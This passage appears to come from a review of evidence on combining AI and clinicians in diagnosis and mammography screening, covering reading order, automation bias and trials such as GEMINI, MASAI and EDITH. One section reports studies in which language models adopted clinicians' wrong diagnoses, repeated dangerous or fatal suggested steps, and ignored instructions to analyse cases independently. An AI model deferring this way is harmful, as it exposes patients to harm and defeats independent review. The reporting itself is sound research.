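Without AI, physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75%, and in Huang and colleagues' study junior specialists were right 35% of the time and residents 23%. Both orders were therefore much better than no AI, and the order made little difference to overall accuracy. However, Everett and colleagues' trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, and the interval around the observed 3-point difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of human first to 7.6 in favour of AI from the start. On the final diagnosis and next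 steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

Seeing the AI's answer early probably helps when the AI is better than the people using it, because they then follow it more closely, but they also follow its mistakes. On the findings for which Fogliato and colleagues expected the reference standard to be most reliable, radiologists who had the AI from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these small differences are real, showing the AI from the start gives more correct final answers unless the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings.

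### What people did with their recorded answers

The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70 revisions, they added a finding the AI had flagged. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they probably passed up many useful corrections.

The AI flagged a finding when its score reached 60%, so the researchers measured the influence of the flags by comparing findings just above and just below that score, which should differ little except for the flag. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by 24 percentage points if the AI was visible from the start and by 11 points if it appeared afterwards. The second group changed so few answers that the flags can't account for most of its 11 points, so the influence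 of an early flag is probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two. The effect was small for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully.

Radiologists who had the AI from the start also agreed more with one another (kappa 0.55 against 0.49). In double reading, this extra agreement could be harmful if it comes from both readers repeating the AI's errors.

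Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were more willing to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). In 11 of those 12, it fell by only one point out of four.

In Huang and colleagues' study, the junior specialists who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. The paper describes switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one as rare, but its figures suggest that they were fairly common. The most accurate of these specialists began with 38 correct diagnoses and 44 wrong ones. Correcting at least 35% of the wrong ones would have raised the total to at least 54, but none of the group finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one at least 8 times.

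PULSE was wrong on 35 of the 82 cases. The specialists who had answered first gave a correct final answer on at most 3 of these, while physicians who had PULSE from the start were right on between 3 and 14. Recording an independent first answer did not keep the specialists' final answers independent of PULSE. By contrast, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy was 37.2% without AI and 57.5% with it, well below the 77.1% that GPT-5 achieved alone.

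In all these human-first designs, the person who recorded the first answer also gave the final one. That person may defend the first answer too stubbornly, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done, or give it up too easily. Under parallel review, the correct diagnoses that the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study abandoned would have gone to an arbitrator, though arbitrators who see the AI's opinion can make the same mistakes.

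The decision to involve someone else should also follow a rule. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If arbitration depends on the first reader asking for it, many disagreements will not be arbitrated.

### Why the results conflict

In the veterinary study, recording an answer first made people agree slightly less with the AI (on 89% of findings, versus 91%). In Huang and colleagues' study, answering first seemed to increase agreement. Specialists who had answered first were right when PULSE was right, or wrong when it was wrong, on 85% to 94% of cases, compared with 63% to 88% for physicians who had PULSE from the start.

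Expertise could explain part of this. The junior specialists were much less accurate than PULSE, so they had good reason to defer to it, whereas the veterinary radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI. But the residents were even less accurate than the junior specialists, and those who had PULSE from the start followed it less closely than the specialists who had answered first.

The tasks also differed. Reopening a list of 33 findings takes more effort than replacing one diagnosis with another. The veterinary AI gave only a percentage and a red triangle for each finding, whereas PULSE drew on published evidence and GPT-4 criticised the physicians' reasoning and its own, which gave people more reason to reconsider. The specialists who answered first in Huang and colleagues' study saw every case twice, and the main difference the second time was the AI's answer. The groups contained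 different people, with no described randomisation, so the study is weak evidence that the order caused the difference.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than a sequential hand-off. This result may not apply to parallel review, because a hand-off between a person and an AI differs from two separate readings with arbitration.

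People can also give the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they relied on it less than they should have. Hiding the AI's answer at first cannot correct this, because someone still has to decide how much weight it deserves when it differs from the human's.

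### When the AI knows the clinician's answer

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first gave the AI their answers along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the system's instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. The AI often failed to do so. The researchers compared 58 of its analyses, half of them produced after it had seen the physician's answers, with answers that physicians had given before seeing any AI output. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had not.

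This complicates the comparison between the two orders. Physicians who answered first received a less independent second opinion, which may be one reason they scored lower. A fairer test would have obtained the AI's analysis before telling it what the physician thought.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. The versions differed partly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each model analysed a case alone, then with a list of diagnoses and next steps from an imaginary clinician. One condition used an expert list that included the correct diagnosis, and another used a list that omitted it and proposed unhelpful or dangerous next steps.

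All 21 model versions included the correct diagnosis more often after seeing the expert list, with an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from models repeating the list. The misleading list reduced inclusion of the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was clear in 14 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it, but extra reasoning did not help every family of models.

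The models also repeated harmful advice. Expert clinicians had graded the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could be fatal, the high-reasoning version of GPT-5 repeated 26%, and the high-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Newer models may do better, but these differences are large enough that a hospital would need to test the exact version it plans to use.

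The average gain from giving the AI a clinician's input overstates the benefit to parallel review. When the clinician already has the right diagnosis, the AI adds little by repeating it. The AI's independent opinion matters most when the clinician is wrong, and in those cases seeing the clinician's input can lead the AI to make the same error instead of disagreeing.

The simplest safeguard is to save the AI's answer before the AI receives the clinician's. This is easy in mammography, where the AI can work from the images alone. It is harder with a language model that reads medical records, because a referral letter or an earlier note may contain the diagnosis the model is supposed to check. A service could remove such opinions from the input, but it would have to avoid removing symptoms or test results with them.

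Lopez and colleagues also tested ways to reduce this influence. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. The researchers also tried running each model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated, from an average of 32.1% to 5.3%, but it might also remove useful but unusual suggestions. Neither method makes the AI's answer independent, so both are better suited to a later discussion between clinician and AI than to the first reading.

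### Haste, time and loss of skill

Clinicians who expect to see the AI's answer might rush their own first answer. Everett and colleagues' trial provides some evidence against this. Physicians who knew that the AI would follow scored 75% on their first answers, almost the same as the 74% scored by physicians without AI in an earlier trial that used the same cases. But the researchers paid these volunteers and asked them to put quality before speed, and clinicians at the end of a long shift might behave differently.

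The recorded answer should also include the management decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, residents saw AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases in which they chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A service that compared only the categories would have missed this influence.

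Answering first seems to add only a modest amount of time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order, though times varied widely between people. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds, about 15%, after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. In parallel review, the first reader doesn't have to go back over the case, so most of the extra time goes into arbitration.

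Regular use of AI may also weaken the human judgement that parallel review depends on. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, examined 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

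The study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. A real loss would affect arbitration as well as first readings. In the worked example from the section on mathematics, a drop in each human's accuracy from 80% to 75% would lower the accuracy of the whole process from 91.2% to 88.1%, even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

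Reading first without AI might help clinicians keep their skills, since they would still practise on every case, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Any benefit would shrink if a service let the AI clear many cases before anyone looked at them. Parallel review also produces a continuous record of unaided judgements, which a service could compare with later outcomes to see if its readers were getting worse.

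## Prospective trials in breast screening

In a prospective trial, the AI reads mammograms as a screening service takes them, and the arbitrators' decisions affect the women screened. Researchers therefore don't have to guess what an arbitrator would have done, or whether readers would have behaved differently with a patient waiting. Trials differ widely in how strictly they separate the human and AI judgements. GEMINI, in Aberdeen, separated them most strictly. ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden and a German study of AI as a third reader kept them apart until the consensus meeting, where colleagues settle doubtful cases. In MASAI, the large Swedish randomised trial, radiologists could see the AI's findings while they read. EDITH, a British trial that began recruiting in 2026, has one group that resembles parallel review and another that resembles MASAI.

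### GEMINI: the AI's opinion stays hidden

GEMINI used the AI as an additional reader, so nobody saw its result until the routine decision was final, and then only if it recommended recall for a woman whom the human readers had cleared. This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women (12.4%). Two or three senior readers then looked again at the images, on which the AI had outlined up to three areas.

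de Vries and colleagues report that this panel recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers in the same group, so the AI's flags led to 10.4% more, or about 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women. Each one took about 122 extra reviews and 5 extra recalls. One in five of the women recalled by the panel had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. An additional read can only add to the cancers that routine screening finds, so detection could not have fallen. The useful results are the size of the gain and what it cost.

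Four of the 11 cancers had already gone through routine arbitration. In each case, one of the original readers had wanted to recall the woman and the arbitrator had decided against it. The AI's flag gave colleagues a reason to reconsider, but its opinion might have been useful during the first arbitration. ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* describes LIBRA, a study in Leeds that tests this by adding the AI as a third independent reading in arbitrated cases.

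The AI may not be the only reason the other seven cancers were found either. The researchers told the panel to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious signs. Panel members also had at least five years' experience, whereas the routine service paired inexperienced readers with experienced ones. A third review by experienced readers with a low threshold for recall would probably find some cancers however the cases were chosen. The study had no comparison group of cleared women reviewed without an AI flag, so it can't measure this effect. Still, the AI picked out 1,345 women from about 10,400 whom routine screening had cleared, and no service could practically have a senior panel review everyone it cleared. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* includes the claim that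 doctors would not have caught these cancers as early without AI, which is probably true of most of them.

Most of the extra cancers also looked worth finding. Seven were invasive, and none of these was of the lowest grade. The other four had not spread beyond the milk ducts, but three were high-grade. With only 11 cancers, the mix could easily differ in another group of women.

The panel cleared the remaining 1,290 women. It spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of all the cases it reviewed. In 53.6% of the dismissals, the reason was no notable change from earlier mammograms. In another 30.2%, the outlined area looked benign, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. An AI that could compare old and new images might have spared the panel much of this work.

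de Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it. They may be right, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women had cancer. GEMINI does not yet have the years of follow-up that revealed most of the wrongly dismissed cancers in Warren and colleagues' experiment, so its results include the AI flags that led to a diagnosis but not the correct flags that the panel rejected. They also can't show whether the extra detections will reduce interval cancers.

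Readers in GEMINI could not see the AI's opinion, but they knew that the study was under way. Routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in earlier data from the same centre. The researchers suggest that readers may have performed better because they were taking part in a study, although longer gaps between screens after the pandemic could also have raised the detection rate.

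### The simulated workflows

The live part of GEMINI increased the readers' workload by 6%. The reductions in workload of up to 31% in its published summary come from simulations, which used the AI's stored outputs to estimate the workload if the second human had not read every case.

The main simulated workflow skipped the second reader when the first reader and the AI both cleared a woman, and kept the live additional read as a safeguard. Skipping the second reader would on its own have reduced recalls by 12.2% and still detected all 106 cancers, because it removed false alarms that only the second reader had raised. The additional read raised recalls by 11.3%. Together, the two steps left the recall rate almost unchanged (a fall of 0.8%) and still detected the 11 extra cancers.

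The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each of the AI's extra cases. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. The live panel always had two or three members, so the lower figures are closer to what the study did. A single reviewer might also recall different women than the panel did.

The researchers specified 17 workflows before they began. Besides the main workflow, three that combined both steps did better than routine screening on every measure tested, with 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers found, 2.9% to 5.6% fewer recalls and 33% to 36% less work. These three used stricter thresholds for one or both steps and missed one or two of the cancers that the main workflow found. All the simulations assume that the first reader would behave the same way without a colleague reading the same images. They also count only cancers diagnosed at screening, so a workflow that keeps all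 106 may still miss others.

### Women whose images the AI never read

During the study, 17,421 women attended screening in Aberdeen. The researchers excluded 93 who opted out and 175 who needed repeat images for technical reasons, leaving 17,153. The images of 4,992 of these women (29.1%) never reached the AI, because an error in old computer code ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI failed to read another 1,260 examinations (10.4% of those sent) because they fell outside its intended use. For example, it accepted only examinations with exactly one of each of the four standard views.

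The computer error does not seem to have biased the results. Routine screening found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women in one group and 10.3 in the other, and the recall rates were 4.2% and 4.4%. But the error shows how much a service's benefit from AI depends on ordinary IT. Spread over all 17,153 women, the 11 extra cancers amount to 0.6 per 1,000 rather than 1.0. Two humans had read every mammogram, so the only loss was the extra cancers the AI might have found. If a service had replaced its second readers with the AI, it would have had to find human readers for thousands of unexpected cases.

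Setting the AI's threshold was also a problem. The manufacturer, Kheiron, recommended recalibrating the AI before the study, but the researchers didn't have the time or the necessary approvals. They used thresholds from older data, and the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in that data. To prevent further changes, the centre froze updates to its mammography machines during the study, which would be impractical for a permanent service. Some of the paper's authors work for Kheiron or DeepHealth, another AI company, but the academic and NHS researchers did the analysis in a workspace that the manufacturer could not access.

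### ScreenTrustCAD and a German study: separate until the meeting

ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023, came before GEMINI and had a slightly less independent design. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result while reading. A case with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it.

Detection increased both when the AI was added to two radiologists and when it replaced one of them. According to de Vries and colleagues, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Because the radiologists and the AI read the same women's images, chance differences between groups of women could not explain the result. However, the people at the consensus meetings could draw on two radiologists' opinions. With only one radiologist and the AI, they would have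 less information and might decide differently.

Recalls fell partly because the AI replaced a radiologist, and reviewers at the meetings accepted its flags only about a third as often as a single radiologist's.

The 2026 German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used much the same design at six sites of one screening unit. Two radiologists from a group of ten read each of 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's result. The two readers and a programme director met to discuss a case if either reader found it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest of its ten risk scores. They could see the AI's result at the meeting.

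The radiologists' readings were less independent of the AI here than in GEMINI, because the radiologists regularly attended these meetings and learned what the AI had found. The researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced later readings. A radiologist who had seen the AI find several faint distortions might look harder for them, or might rely on the AI to find them.

The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding the AI raised the total to 115, an increase of 9.5%. It also increased the cases sent to the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 (61%) and recalls from 689 to 838 (22%).

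| Who flagged the case | Cases at the meeting | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 7% |
| One or both radiologists, but not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33% |

The meetings were less than half as likely to recall a woman flagged only by the AI as one flagged only by humans. Yet about 1.2% of flagged cases in each group led to a cancer diagnosis, so the women recalled after an AI flag were about twice as likely to have cancer (7% against 3%). Dembrower and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ScreenTrustCAD. This pattern suggests that meetings require stronger evidence for an AI flag than for a human one. But the human group includes women whom both radiologists had flagged, which would raise its recall rate, and the difference in cancer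 rates is based on 23 cancers. The study also did not follow the women whom the meetings cleared, so the number of cancers among the 712 AI flags and 627 human flags they dismissed is unknown.

The last row helps explain why agreement is useful even when a service sends every flag to a meeting. When a radiologist and the AI independently suspected cancer in the same woman, the chance that she had it was about 1 in 4 before anyone at the meeting saw her images, compared with roughly 1 in 80 when only one of them suspected it.

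The AI and the radiologists also missed different types of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, and all nine belonged to a group that tends to grow slowly and respond to hormone treatment. The researchers note that finding more of these could add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included 4 triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, and the AI was about as sensitive as the average radiologist for aggressive cancers overall, but they are a reason for caution about removing a human reader. The researchers estimate that one radiologist with the AI would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, with 704 recalls. That is more cancers than two radiologists found, although the two sets of cancers would differ.

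Each extra cancer detected required 86 extra case reviews at the meeting and 15 extra recalls, three times as many recalls as in GEMINI. The German meetings recalled 17% of the women flagged by the AI alone, while the GEMINI panel recalled 4%. One likely reason is that the German AI flagged fewer of the women whom humans had cleared (5.6% of all those screened, compared with 12.4% in GEMINI), so its flags may have been more convincing. The German meetings also seem to have had a low threshold for recall in general, since they recalled about half of the cases that the radiologists sent to them.

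The AI's threshold could probably be better. It gave some women its highest score only because of calcium specks that it rated as moderately suspicious, and none of these women turned out to have cancer. The researchers suggest leaving these cases out and adding women with the second-highest score and a possible mass. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other women.

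### MASAI: the AI guides the readers

The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI arm, the radiologists' readings were deliberately not independent of the AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each woman a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images for scores of 1 to 9, and two read them for a score of 10. Lund University adds that the AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

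The radiologists therefore knew something about the AI's judgement before they made their own. According to the German study, this was meant to create a "beneficial bias", with low scores discouraging false alarms and high scores discouraging missed cancers. This is not parallel review, though it may be a good way to run a screening service. The trial kept no unaided human reading to compare with the AI's, so it cannot show how often the two would have disagreed, how arbitrators would have settled those disagreements, or how many cancers both would have missed independently.

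MASAI also changed several things at once. Most women had one human reader instead of two, and the readers saw the AI's risk scores and marks. A difference between the groups therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes. If the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer, the only person who could catch the error was a single radiologist who had seen that score.

Sánchez gives the results from the trial's successive analyses:

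| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and that group's radiologists did 44% less reading. In an earlier analysis of 80,033 women, 2.2% were recalled with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The full results on interval cancers followed in January 2026.

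### Why MASAI did not establish a fall in interval cancers

Like Warren and colleagues' experiment, MASAI tested for non-inferiority, with a margin of up to 20% more interval cancers. A margin is necessary because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, and a service that saves almost half of its reading time might accept a small loss.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its test, which required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1.20. It did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

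The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sánchez reports a P value of 0.41, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about two out of five trials.

AusDoc and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both reported that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12%. That is the trial's best single estimate, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AusDoc also reported 21% fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and 27% fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types (43 against 59). Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, and Sánchez presents them only as descriptions of what happened.

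The increase in sensitivity is better supported (P = 0.031), but it does not show that interval cancers fell, because sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women diagnosed at screening or before the next round. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so the extra detections alone account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

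In MASAI, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, if they fell at all. The extra detections would be a clear benefit if they replaced cancers that women would otherwise have discovered later, at a more dangerous stage. But most of them must be cancers that would have gone undetected until at least the next screening round, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer a round or more earlier may still be worthwhile, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

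Randomisation still gives MASAI an important advantage over the studies with more independent reading, because researchers can compare interval cancers between its groups. They can't tell, however, which cancers a radiologist would have missed unaided. In GEMINI and the German study, researchers can see who found each cancer. But every woman whose images the AI could read also had them read by humans, so there is no comparable group without AI in which to count later interval cancers. To learn whether parallel review reduces interval cancers, researchers need a randomised trial in which one group has parallel review.

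### EDITH: a randomised test of both approaches

EDITH comes close to this. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, which official announcements round up to nearly 700,000. The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day belongs to the same group. Women take part unless they opt out. There are three groups of equal size:

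- In the control group, two humans read every mammogram.
- In the first AI group, one human reads and the AI then takes the place of the second reader.
- In the second AI group, the AI reads first and its result decides whether one or two humans read, with that result available to them.

A disagreement about recall goes to a third expert or a panel. In the second AI group, a very high AI score also leads to arbitration, regardless of the human readers' opinions. This rule prevents a single radiologist from dismissing the cases the AI scores highest, although the arbitrators still can.

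The first AI group is much closer to parallel review, since the human reads before the AI's result is available. The second has the same weakness as MASAI if the aim is two independent opinions. Each centre will run all three arrangements with the same AI system, so differences between hospitals or products should not distort the comparison. The trial will also record arbitration rates, the time readers spend on each task and how their behaviour changes with the AI's threshold.

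When the human and the AI both clear a woman in the first AI group, only one person has looked at her images. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (May 2026) says that at least two human experts will make final decisions about cancer detection. That can be true if it refers only to decisions to recall, but many women would surely think it covers normal results too. The current version, *Information for the public*, omits this sentence and says that at least one human expert will look at all images. It also describes the AI as accurate, whereas the May sheet described it as accurate as a human expert.

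EDITH's two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers consider 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to 2 extra recalls per 1,000. Each group should have about 220,000 women. If screening finds cancer in about 9 women per 1,000, groups of this size are enough to estimate a difference in detection to within roughly 0.6 per 1,000, or a little less precisely after allowing for the grouping by clinic day.

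GEMINI's main results left out women whose images the AI could not read. In EDITH, two humans read such images, and the trial still counts the women in the group to which it assigned their clinic day. Technical failures will therefore reduce the measured benefit, as they would in a real service.

The trial has started later than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced the trial in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems would be in use from April. The registry entry later gave May 2026 as the date for the first participants. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, from November 2026, reports that recruitment has begun in Cambridge, the first of the 30 sites, and that the trial tests four AI systems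 for accuracy. Each centre may also have a short introductory period in which two humans read as usual and can consider the AI's result, so that staff can get used to the system.

The government hopes the trial will allow one specialist to do work that now takes two. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, warns in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that it won't be a quick fix. More than a fifth of the breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, and enrolment will continue until late 2028 even on the original timetable.

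Results on interval cancers will take longer still. The researchers plan their first analysis before these data are available, and a final one after women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. For women who join in late 2028, that means late 2031 at the earliest. EDITH should estimate the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did, but the result may not be decisive. Suppose that 3 women in 1,000 have an interval cancer, as in Warren and colleagues' London data, and that AI reduces the number by 12%, the reduction that headlines have credited to MASAI. With about 650 interval cancers in the control group, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.79 to 0.98, and allowing for the grouping by clinic day would widen it further, so even a trial of this size could only just detect the reduction.

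## Routine services: AI as a check on human readings

Some screening services have used AI in ordinary practice since 2021, and their records cover more women than any completed trial. The records also show how clinicians treat the AI in routine work. But the services don't randomly assign women to an AI reading, so a difference in results may come from the women, the readers or the year rather than the AI.

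### The safety net in Germany

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each case, and any case that either finds suspicious goes to a consensus conference. Even so, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, used image-viewing software from Vara, a Berlin company with staff among the paper's authors. The software tags just over half of examinations as normal, and radiologists see this tag in their worklist before they open the images. The software also has what Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net. It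 classes about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious but hides this until a radiologist has called the examination normal. It then shows an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist has to keep or change the decision.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The AI classed 3,959 of their examinations as highly suspicious, but the alert appeared for 2,233 because the radiologist had already found the other images suspicious. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 alerts (48%). The table compares these cases with those in which the AI tagged an examination as normal but a radiologist sent it to the consensus conference.

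| | AI highly suspicious, radiologist had called it normal | AI normal, radiologist suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Sent to the consensus conference | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Disagreements per cancer found | 11 | 402 |

One cancer for every 11 alerts is a very good return compared with GEMINI's additional read, which needed about 122 reviews for each extra cancer. The strict threshold explains part of the difference. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because GEMINI's AI flags came after both humans had finished, whereas in PRAIM the alert went to one radiologist while a colleague was reading the same images separately. For 59% of the women in the AI group, that colleague was not using the software. The second radiologist might have flagged some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and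 colleagues write would otherwise have been missed.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women probably had cancer, since arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' experiment dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out how many did after two to three years of follow-up. The consensus conferences also cleared half of the women whose radiologists had accepted the alert.

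The safety net keeps the first reading mostly independent of the AI, but the normal tag does not, because radiologists know from its presence or absence whether the AI classified the examination as normal. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may discourage false alarms through automation bias. In the raw counts, radiologists sent about 5% of normal-tagged examinations to the conference with or without the software, so the tag did not obviously make them less watchful. However, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations with the software and 25 in 107,164 without it. This difference is of borderline statistical significance and could reflect chance or differences between the groups.

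### When readers choose which cases get AI

Radiologists in PRAIM could use the AI software or their usual viewer for each examination. Many of them read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software could not at first enlarge all four images together, and because a consensus conference runs more smoothly if everyone has marked the images in the same program. This left more of the suspicious examinations in the group without AI, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have understated the AI's effect on cancer detection.

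The researchers learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that the radiologists would use AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag. They then weighted each examination by the probability of the opposite choice, which gave the most influence to examinations where using AI and not using it were about equally likely. Suppose a pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 normal-tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so each set counts as 9 examinations. A pair who always used AI would contribute nothing, because they have no unaided readings to compare.

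| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. Adjusting is sensible because some radiologists recall many more women than others, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends entirely on the adjustment.

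The adjustment may also be incomplete, because the normal tag divides examinations into only two groups. If a radiologist opened an untagged examination, saw an obvious tumour and switched viewers, the adjustment would not fully remove the effect, and the AI would again look worse than it was. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check would not have exposed a bias of a few per cent.

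More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. As with MASAI, the benefit to the women can be measured only by counting later interval cancers.

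### Before and after in Copenhagen

The Capital Region of Denmark avoided the problem of reader choice by changing its whole programme on one day, 18 November 2021. Until then, two radiologists had read every mammogram. Afterwards, one senior radiologist read those the AI scored low, and two radiologists read the rest with the help of the AI's marks. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes the AI as the first reader of the low-score cases and the radiologist as the second. If the two disagree, the case goes to a consensus list. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, two radiologists then discuss the case or bring in a third, so a radiologist always makes the final decision.

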